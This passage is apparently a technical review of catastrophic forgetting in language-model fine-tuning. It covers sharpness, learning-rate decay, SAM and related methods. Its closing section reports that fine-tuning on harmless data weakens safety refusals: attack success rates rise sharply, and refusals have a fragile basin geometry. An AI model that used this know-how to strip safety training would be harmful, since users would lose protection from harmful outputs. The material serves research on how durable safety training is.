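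Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that real networks train close to this boundary. Sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, and the parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. Sharpness stayed near 2/η while the loss continued to fall, though unevenly. The researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

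A lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.01 until sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the rate by a third. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300. Nearly all language models finish pretraining with a falling learning rate (*learning-rate decay*) because this lowers the final loss. Decay may therefore also let the model move into a sharper region.

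The threshold is exactly 2/η only when every update uses the whole dataset. Momentum changes it, to 3.8/η for a common form with a momentum factor of 0.9. With small batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although higher learning rates still tend to keep it lower. Language-model training also uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Learning-rate decay should therefore increase a language model's sharpness, but the formula doesn't give the amount.

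### Does decay or the number of tokens matter more?

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that catastrophic overtraining is due more to learning-rate decay than to the number of tokens. They measured sharpness at many pretraining checkpoints of five language models by adding a little random noise to the weights and checking how much the predictions changed. This method reflects average curvature across all directions rather than the largest eigenvalue, but the two closely followed each other in a 14-million-parameter model.

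The most informative models were SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Sharpness stayed about level while the rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps with the same settings. Forgetting and sharpness jumped at the same point in pretraining. If the number of tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have grown steadily during the long period when the learning rate was constant. However, developers often change the training data when they start lowering the learning rate, and the new data could also affect both.

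A direct test did not confirm that learning-rate decay increases sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that the different training data affected the result, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the causal link is correlational.

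*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing models pretrained on the same data with and without learning rate decay. In the 1-billion-parameter model, decay made the average curvature of the loss two to three times as high on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Models without decay had a higher pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 points higher at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. These scores cover instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, so they don't measure forgetting separately.

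The number of pretraining tokens probably matters apart from learning-rate decay. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, so the final learning rate can't explain why those trained on more tokens were more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise. Training models for different lengths at the same constant learning rate would help separate the effect of token count from that of decay.

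### Why a higher fine-tuning rate causes more forgetting

The learning rate has the opposite effect during fine-tuning, where a lower rate usually protects the old domain. To check that this isn't just because the model learns less, Rofin and colleagues compared models at equal training loss on the new data. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at a range of constant learning rates and tracked their average accuracy on six general benchmarks. All four lost some general ability, and at the same training loss they lost more when trained at higher rates.

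The researchers also measured *representation drift*, the change in the model's internal activations. For a given layer, they found the main directions in which the activations vary before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the principal angles between the two sets. At equal training loss, higher learning rates rotated these directions further.

Larger parameter changes could explain part of the extra forgetting, since Springer and colleagues found that higher learning rates moved the parameters further. Rofin and colleagues argue that these differences in forgetting don't simply come from larger parameter changes, because all the models reached the same loss. But two models can reach the same loss even if their parameters moved very different distances.

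A closer look at the first 100 updates suggests why large steps are inefficient. As Rofin and colleagues moved along a single update, the representations rotated at a nearly constant rate, while the new-task loss fell by less and less. Suppose the new task's gradient has length 1 and its loss has curvature h along the step. A step with learning rate η then lowers the loss by η − ½hη². If the rotation is proportional to η, the rotation per unit of improvement is proportional to

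1 / (1 − ½hη)

With a curvature of 10, this is 1.11 at a learning rate of 0.02 and 2 at 0.1. The larger steps therefore rotate the representations 1.8 times as far for the same improvement, if the rotations from successive steps add up. Since h and η appear only as a product, doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. At the edge of stability, where the product reaches 2, the step no longer lowers the loss.

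In OLMo 1, starting from a later, sharper checkpoint affected each update in much the same way as using a higher learning rate. A sharper base model could therefore forget more for two reasons. Its old-domain loss rises faster for the same change in weights, and large steps reduce its new-domain loss less efficiently, so the weights drift further before the model has learned the new task.

### A diagonal network

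In the earlier regression problems, any learning rate low enough for training to converge leads to the same solution. But the learning rate can affect forgetting when each weight is the product of two parameters, w = uv. Rofin and colleagues studied such a *diagonal network* with 100 weights. Pretraining had given it nonzero weights at positions 23 to 66, and the new task required nonzero weights at positions 0 to 45. Because there were fewer training examples than weights, many solutions fitted the new data.

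All the networks reached a training loss near zero. Those trained with high learning rates lost a large share of the weights that only the old task needed, while those trained with low rates stayed closer to their pretrained weights.

A simplified case shows how random batches can erase a weight that the new task doesn't need. Suppose the weight is the product of two equal factors, u and v, and one batch pushes it down with a gradient of size r while the next pushes it up with a gradient of the same size. In ordinary regression the two steps would cancel, but here the first multiplies u and v by 1 − ηr and the second by 1 + ηr, so together they multiply each factor by 1 − η²r². If ηr is 0.1, the weight loses about 2% of its value over the two steps. At half the learning rate, it loses about 0.5% over two steps, or 1% over four.

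Rofin and colleagues also compared runs with the same learning rate but different initial sharpness. The network that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more, as in the language models. The example shows that the learning rate can affect which solution training reaches, but we can't infer from such a simple network how large the effect is in a language model.

### How well small learning rates work in practice

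Most of the language models that Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their comparison also used training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training examples rather than new ones. If a higher learning rate gave better results on new examples, it might still be worth the extra forgetting.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three models on about 10,000 worked examples of medical calculations based on patient notes and measured test performance. They kept the checkpoint with the best medical score in each run. The table shows scores in percent. The general score covers instruction following, grade-school mathematics and code.

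| Model | Medical, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the higher rate. Gemma did better on both with the lower rate. The higher rate improved the Qwen models' medical performance, so the choice depends on how much general ability one is willing to lose.

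Lin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on forgetting for a fixed improvement on the new task. The bound shrinks with the step size, but not to zero. Their analysis suggests that large steps are riskier when the training examples contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Their experiments on classifying shopping results fit this. When the training examples contained only the correct labels, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶, but when they also contained written reasoning, the lower rate worked better.

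A lower learning rate doesn't always protect general ability. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 64.2% on instruction following before fine-tuning on reasoning examples. After one pass through the data, it scored 54.3% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but only 40.5% with 10⁻⁵. The lower rate also produced a smaller gain on competition mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate made up most of the difference in mathematics but raised instruction following only to 41.6%. Instruction following may drop early in this kind of training and recover later. If so, the model trained at the lower rate had not yet reached the recovery.

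## Pretraining for flatter minima

The checkpoints compared in the last section differed in more than curvature, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra forgetting was due to curvature. Watts and colleagues changed the curvature on purpose by pretraining similar models with and without methods that favour flat regions of the loss. They then fine-tuned the models on the same data and compared how much they forgot.

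### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current parameters. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method from 2021, tries to lower the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each update uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters.
2. Move a distance ρ along the gradient, which is uphill.
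3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
4. Go back to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

Suppose the loss is ½yx², where x and y are parameters and y is positive. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so these points form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley is flatter where y is smaller. At x = 0.01 and y = 10, the ordinary gradient pushes y down with a strength of only ½x² = 0.00005. SAM uses the gradient computed after an uphill move, which takes x to about 0.06 when ρ = 0.05. The push on y there is 0.0018, or 36 times as strong. Plain gradient descent would reach the floor with y almost unchanged, while SAM also moves along the floor towards smaller y, where the valley is flatter.

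More generally, the second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/|g|, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the current parameters. The added term is the gradient of ρ|g|, so SAM roughly minimises the loss plus a penalty on the gradient's length. The penalty still has an effect near a minimum, because each small batch has a nonzero gradient even where the average gradient is zero. If the model's probabilities match the data, the average squared length of single-example gradients equals the trace of the Fisher matrix, which equals the trace of the Hessian. Shortening these gradients therefore lowers the average curvature. When every update uses the whole dataset, SAM tends to reduce the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead. Watts and colleagues used small batches, so they expected SAM mainly to reduce the trace.

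SAM computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Watts and colleagues therefore also tested two changes that need no extra compute. One was a higher peak learning rate, which should limit sharpness through the edge of stability. The other was a shorter learning-rate decay, the phase that Rofin and colleagues had linked to sharper base models.

### Small models

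The main experiments used models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The team did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned on code, two mathematics datasets, instructions and text about music, using up to 10 million tokens and a wide range of learning rates, which let them compare whole learning–forgetting frontiers. They tuned the pretraining learning rates for AdamW, the usual optimizer, and reused them for SAM, which gave AdamW a slight advantage.

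The clearest result came from 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens. When the models were fine-tuned to the same loss on code, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 for the one pretrained with AdamW and about 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM, an 80% smaller increase. SAM's benefit was also large for music. It was smallest for instructions, probably because the instruction data were most like the pretraining text.

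SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining, as expected if SAM counteracts catastrophic overtraining. At 800 pretraining tokens per parameter, the advantage was also larger for the 60- and 150-million-parameter models than for the 20-million-parameter model.

In an earlier version of their paper, Watts and colleagues found that SAM gave a higher pretraining loss than AdamW at 20 and 60 million parameters, although the two matched at 150 million. SAM might therefore reduce forgetting simply because it learns more slowly, which would act like stopping pretraining early. To test this, they compared base models with equal pretraining loss and found that the SAM models still forgot less. On code, music and one of the mathematics datasets, AdamW models started to forget more once their base loss fell to around 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested.

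Two changes that take less compute, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay, also worked. For the 60-million-parameter model, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but higher rates, tested up to 0.003, gave better frontiers after fine-tuning on code. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best frontier. These frontiers plot the pretraining loss after fine-tuning rather than its increase, so a worse base model doesn't look better just because its loss rises less.

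Using SAM only during the decay phase kept much of its benefit. If this phase is 10% of training, SAM adds about 10% to the training compute, instead of the 100% it would add if used throughout.

The flatter models also degraded less when their parameters were changed without fine-tuning. *Quantisation*, for example, stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Quantising a 60-million-parameter model to 4 bits, after pretraining on 24 billion tokens, raised its loss by 0.14 if it was pretrained with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. Adding random noise to the parameters also harmed the SAM models less. SAM's benefit therefore does not come only from changing the direction of fine-tuning.

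### A billion-parameter model

To test SAM at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM doubles the compute for this last stage, which adds only about 1% to the total. They then fine-tuned both versions and compared them at similar loss on the new domain. At this scale, they measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten benchmarks.

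The SAM version started slightly lower, at 42.9 compared with 43.2, but forgot less on three datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |

Both versions' drops in score were measured from 43.2, so SAM's drop includes the gap between 43.2 and its lower starting score. The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because Watts and colleagues' conference slides give 35% for MetaMath as well as for Tülu-3.

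Watts and colleagues write in their results that SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but in their conclusion they write that it did not reduce forgetting on the fourth, MusicPile. The tables include benchmark scores only for the base models and their quantised versions, so they don't resolve the contradiction. It is safest to count SAM as successful on only the other three datasets.

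A gain in the benchmark average can also come mostly from one benchmark. The reported 40% reduction in damage is based on the average after 4-bit quantisation, which fell to 38.9 with AdamW and 40.6 with SAM. About 80% of that 1.7-point difference came from GSM8K, where AdamW fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and SAM only from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks together, SAM reduced the damage by about 17%, measured in the same way. In the MetaMath result, the average also combines learning with forgetting, because training on mathematics should raise the GSM8K score.

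### Testing the quadratic approximation

These results show that the interventions work, but not that they work by lowering curvature. Watts and colleagues therefore tested how well the curvature term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, predicts the rise in pretraining loss in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. For each run, they calculated the predicted loss from the actual displacement and compared it with the measured loss. They repeated this for both optimizers, five pretraining lengths from 12 to 192 billion tokens, and different fine-tuning learning rates.

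The prediction was usually too high, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates and after long pretraining. It was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and among the AdamW models, most accurate for those pretrained at the highest peak learning rates. The approximation therefore worked best for flat models that fine-tuning changed only a little.

One likely reason for the overestimate is that, far from the base model, the loss rises less steeply than a quadratic. Another is that the prediction leaves out the slope term. If the base model hasn't quite reached a minimum, part of the displacement may still lower the pretraining loss. The comparison doesn't show how much of the overestimate comes from each.

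The prediction is usually too high, so it can serve as a rough ceiling on forgetting, which is how Watts and colleagues use it. But it is least accurate for AdamW models with long pretraining, where SAM helps most, so it will tend to exaggerate SAM's advantage. For example, if the predicted rises were 1.0 for AdamW and 0.15 for SAM, and the measured rises were 0.5 and 0.1, the predicted gap would be 0.85 and the real one 0.4. The ceiling also may not hold elsewhere, since Springer and colleagues found that the expansion underestimated the damage from larger changes.

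The second test checked whether the interventions reduced directional curvature along the fine-tuning displacement. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0004, this curvature rose with the length of pretraining for both optimizers, but it rose more slowly with SAM and stayed lower throughout. Each increase in the peak pretraining learning rate, across the range tested, also lowered it.

Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by making the loss flatter along the fine-tuning direction, not by making fine-tuning move the parameters less. This is plausible because Adam's step length depends mostly on the learning rate, and Springer and colleagues found that the distance moved hardly changed with the length of pretraining. But SAM could do both, and Watts and colleagues don't report the distances. They also measured curvature at a fixed learning rate, while the 80% reduction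 compares models at equal fine-tuning loss, which the two models might reach at different learning rates. Reporting distance and curvature for the runs matched on loss would settle the question.

### The reparameterisation objection

A more basic problem with sharpness is that the same network can often be written with different parameters that give identical outputs but very different sharpness. Watts and colleagues acknowledge this problem by citing *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. If a network can be rewritten this way, sharpness alone can't determine how much it will forget.

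Suppose a model multiplies its input by uv, where u and v are parameters, and the old loss is ½(uv − 1)². The minima u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same prediction for every input. The sharpness at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

Now let gradient descent with very small steps fit a new task that needs uv = 2. The old loss rises to 0.5 from either starting point, although one was 50 times as sharp as the other:

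| | u = v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 100 |
| Directional curvature | 2 | 100 |
| Squared distance moved | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Predicted forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Actual forgetting | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Directional curvature equals the sharpness here, so it helps only when combined with the distance moved. The sharper version needs a much shorter move to learn the same thing, so its higher curvature and shorter distance largely cancel in ½ΔᵀHΔ. Rescaling the parameters by fixed factors, and the displacement to match, leaves this quantity exactly unchanged. It is therefore a sounder basis for comparing two networks than either curvature or sharpness, as long as the moves are small enough for the expansion to hold.

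How the parameters are written can still affect training, because optimizers don't rescale their steps to match. A step of 0.01 in v changes uv by 0.01 in the first version and 0.1 in the second. If Adam moves both networks equally far at the same learning rate, the function computed by the sharper one will change more. Sharpness can then be informative for a particular optimizer and learning rate, even though it isn't a property of the function the network computes.

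Watts and colleagues' noise test avoids the simplest form of the objection. They scaled the noise in each layer to between 0.9% and 2.5% of the size of that layer's weights. Changing u and v by 1% each has the same effect on uv in both versions of the example, so shifting scale from one layer to another couldn't have produced SAM's advantage in this test.

A language model's loss can also look flatter without the model becoming more robust. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) splits sharpness into one part from how the loss responds to the model's output scores and another from how those scores curve as the parameters change. In transformers trained on web text, the first part was much larger than the second after the first few steps. A model can reduce the first part just by becoming overconfident. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature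 of the loss with respect to the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one token. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, whether or not that token is correct.

Overconfidence is unlikely to explain all of SAM's benefit in Watts and colleagues' experiments. They measured forgetting directly, and SAM models forgot less even when their base loss on held-out text was the same. Confident mistakes would have raised that loss. But overconfidence could account for some of the fall in directional curvature, so the size of that fall may not reflect how much more robust the model became.

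### Using SAM during fine-tuning

An earlier study found that SAM also reduced forgetting when applied during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama models to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned them on a second dataset with either AdamW or SAM. They tested the models on general knowledge, reading and reasoning, and the table shows the average scores in percent.

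| Model | Second dataset | Before | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Open-Platypus | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | Open-Platypus | 51.9 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | ShareGPT | 51.9 | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | MetaMath | 51.9 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | Open-Platypus | 61.5 | 52.2 | 62.0 |

SAM prevented nearly all the forgetting in three of the four cases where AdamW caused any. However, to equalize compute, the SAM runs made one pass through the data and the AdamW runs made two. Training for half as many updates could reduce forgetting by itself, and the table doesn't show how well each model learned the new data. Comparing the models at equal new-domain loss, as Watts and colleagues did, would be fairer.

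It is also less clear why SAM should help here. Forgetting depends on the curvature of the old loss, but during fine-tuning SAM flattens the new one. Flattening the new loss may also flatten the old one if the datasets are similar, which would fit the smaller benefit on mathematics. SAM might also make fine-tuning move the weights less far or in a different direction.

Li and colleagues support the link between forgetting and sharpness by comparing three 7B models, one trained only on Alpaca and two trained further on increasingly different data. The models that had forgotten more had sharper loss landscapes, but the average sharpness scores ranged only from 74.6 to 78.5. They measured sharpness after training, so it could be a result of the forgetting.

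They also describe SAM as complementary to existing methods. On Open-Platypus, adding SAM to replay raised the average score from 48.1 to 51.1, and adding SAM to a weight-averaging method raised the score from 51.0 to 52.0. Neither combination beat SAM alone, which scored 52.2. SAM alone had already brought the score back to its original level, so this experiment left little room for a combination to do better.

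### Keeping updates out of sensitive directions

A third approach leaves the base model's curvature as it is and tries to avoid moving the weights along the sharpest directions during fine-tuning. These directions are hard to find in a model with billions of parameters. Elastic weight consolidation uses one Fisher value per parameter, which ignores interactions between parameters. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead takes the directions from the pretrained weights and needs no old data.

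Any weight matrix can be split into components, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength and sends it out along another direction. This is the *singular value decomposition*. The method takes the 768 strongest components of each selected matrix and adds this penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

W₀ and W are the matrices before and during fine-tuning. The columns of U and V are the output and input directions of the strongest components, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty applies only to changes that connect the strong input directions to the strong output directions. Protecting no components gives ordinary fine-tuning, and protecting all of them penalises every weight change equally.

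The evidence that these directions are the sensitive ones is only moderate. In the first attention layer of the three models tested, the strongest components covered 5% of the matrix's possible changes and contained about 20% of the total squared gradient. That is four times what an even spread would give, but the other 80% lies outside the protected block.

The researchers fine-tuned all three models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on six others covering general knowledge, instruction following and safety.

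| Model | Maths: base | Maths: ordinary | Maths: protected | Other: base | Other: ordinary | Other: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

Protection reduced the average drop in scores on the other benchmarks by about half for the larger Qwen model and a quarter for the smaller one, without lowering mathematics scores. The differences are only a point or two, so the comparison needs repeating with other data. The smaller model still lost 4.6 points, perhaps because much of the sensitivity lies outside the protected directions. The method used 6% more GPU time and about 60% more peak memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

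Llama showed no forgetting on average even without protection, which the slope term may explain. Its gradients for mathematics and the other benchmarks mostly aligned, so training on mathematics also improved performance on the others. In the Qwen models, the alignment was weaker and changed sign between layers. Avoiding sharp directions can reduce only the damage from curvature, so it should help most when the new domain's gradient doesn't already help the old domain.

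## Harmless fine-tuning data and the loss of safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if its data contain nothing harmful. The old domain here is harmful requests, and the new domain may be everyday instructions or school mathematics, which seem unrelated to refusing.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that the models answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.

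| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, but extra passes through the data didn't always. Replay helped only partly. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to GPT-3.5's Alpaca data reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 instead didn't reduce it further.

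### How large the effect is in newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples. The *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on general knowledge (MMLU) also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss of safety is easier to separate from general damage in Qwen2.5-7B, whose attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after 100 examples while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

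Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much less lasting harm. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRAs on five harmless datasets, and tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts after every pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and rarer after that. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting level, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer than before, and only the smallest Llama was worse on average. Developers would usually keep a late checkpoint, because the late ones did best on the new task.

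LoRAs probably explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a LoRA, and its attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. The two teams also used different prompts and judges.

Some of the harm measured after fine-tuning reflects a change in answer format rather than a loss of refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. Qi and colleagues report that their models remained coherent, so this problem is unlikely to explain their 2023 results.

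### Basins and the direction of a move

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the parameters of chat models along straight lines and tested the models at each distance. They compared three kinds of direction:

- **Random directions** add independent noise to every parameter. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.001, and its mathematics and general-knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, and to zero at 0.006.
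- **Worst-case directions** come from an optimizer that searches for the steepest way uphill. All the abilities tested disappeared at the smallest distance tried.
- **Fine-tuning directions** follow the displacement of a real training run. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version resembled a random one. Along the Alpaca direction, the basin was narrower and its walls were steeper.

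Fine-tuning aimed deliberately at removing safety training made refusals collapse much sooner, although other abilities survived.

Chen and colleagues estimate, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, and more than 65% do at 0.02. These results are hard to reconcile with a coding score of zero at 0.006. The paper also gives the noise level for its safety guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Most small random changes are clearly harmless, but it is uncertain how small they have to be.

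The flat floor of the basin appears only with pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and always does whichever is more probable. If noise lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still refuses and passes the test, but its loss on the refusal rises from 0.01 to 0.51. It fails only once the probability drops below 0.5. When Chen and colleagues used a likelihood-based benchmark instead, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. A flat safety score doesn't mean that the loss has zero curvature, and refusals can lose most of their margin before a pass-or-fail score changes.

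Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect isn't the whole explanation. Noisy copies of Qwen still refused, but in different words. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so the noise was strong enough to change individual tokens without changing whether the copies refused.

Distance alone is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will cause damage. Noise of 0.003 in each of Qwen's roughly 7 billion parameters moves the model about 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the size of the basin. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved it only 3.14, about an eightieth as far. If such a short move did as much damage as random noise at the edge of the basin, the curvature along it would be about 6,400 times the average, assuming a quadratic surface. That would be an even stronger bias toward sharp directions than Peng and colleagues found in small networks, where the ratio was around a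 thousand. A reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 359 away from its starting point, outside the supposed basin, but is still capable.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues show that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model more than random noise that moves its parameters just as far. They pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with noise in its weights to widen its basin. The largest random perturbation raised its web-text loss from 3.11 to 3.52, while fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it to 4.95 after moving the parameters a hundredth as far. This contradicts their proposal that, at equal distance, random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning. They reasoned that fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, but it improves the model on the new domain, and nothing in the process protects performance on the old one. The noise-trained model was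 still the most robust of those compared, both to strong noise and to long fine-tuning moves, so robustness to noise is useful for ranking models.

They also prove a limit that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a model's average score when every parameter has random noise of size σ. Moving the parameters a distance D changes this average by at most

D / (σ√(2π))

With σ = 0.003, a move of 0.001 can lower the average score by at most 13 percentage points. For moves longer than about 0.0075, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer restricts how far the score can fall. The Alpaca run moved about 400 times that far.

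### A path that bends into sensitive directions

The basin study leaves open why ordinary fine-tuning would find the steep directions. In a space of billions of dimensions, the gradient of an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to the few directions on which refusals depend. Max Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out perpendicular to these directions and still curve into them. (This is a different Springer from the one who studied overtraining.)

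They assume that the safety-trained model is at a minimum of its loss on refusals, and they require three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher matrix for refusals has a few large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the rest are negligible.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along these sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning loss curves so that its path of steepest descent turns into the sensitive directions. The strength of this turning is γ.

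The damage then follows from the same reasoning as for an accelerating car. Let n be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and K the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. With very small steps, the parameters move at velocity −n. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Kn, so the velocity changes at the rate +Kn. Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The displacement is approximately

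Δ ≈ −tn + ½t²Kn

The first term has no component along the sensitive directions, by the second condition. If the component of Kn along them has length γ, the parameters drift a distance ½γt² into those directions. With curvature λ along them, the second-order expansion gives

rise in refusal loss ≈ ½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the fine-tuning gradient pointed partly along the sensitive directions from the start, the drift would be proportional to t and the damage to t², so doubling the time would only quadruple the damage.

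For example, let the refusal loss be 50x² and the fine-tuning loss −y − 0.1xy, so that λ is 100 and γ is 0.1. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the fine-tuning loss slopes only along y, which doesn't affect refusals. As y grows, a slope along x appears and moves x away from zero. At t = 1, x is about 0.05 and the refusal loss is about 0.125. At t = 2, x is about 0.2 and the refusal loss is about 2.

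### What the proof and the experiments support

Max Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their proof does not establish this. It leaves an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (ten times as large at t = 0.1).

This gap can matter. Suppose the refusal loss in the example were 50(x − 0.05y²)². Its slope and curvature at the start would be the same as before, so all three conditions would still hold. But the floor of its valley would bend the same way as the path, so the refusal loss would stay close to zero. An appendix excludes this case by requiring the coupling to be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions, though the proof there has the same t³ error.

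The formula depends on how γ is defined. In the formal definition, γ already includes the curvature of the refusal loss, so the calculation gives γ²t⁴/8, although the paper's main result also includes λ. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so even its first update could move the model in the sensitive directions when the gradient is perpendicular to them.

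The experiments give some support for the first condition. Max Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but those eigenvalues also fell off steeply.

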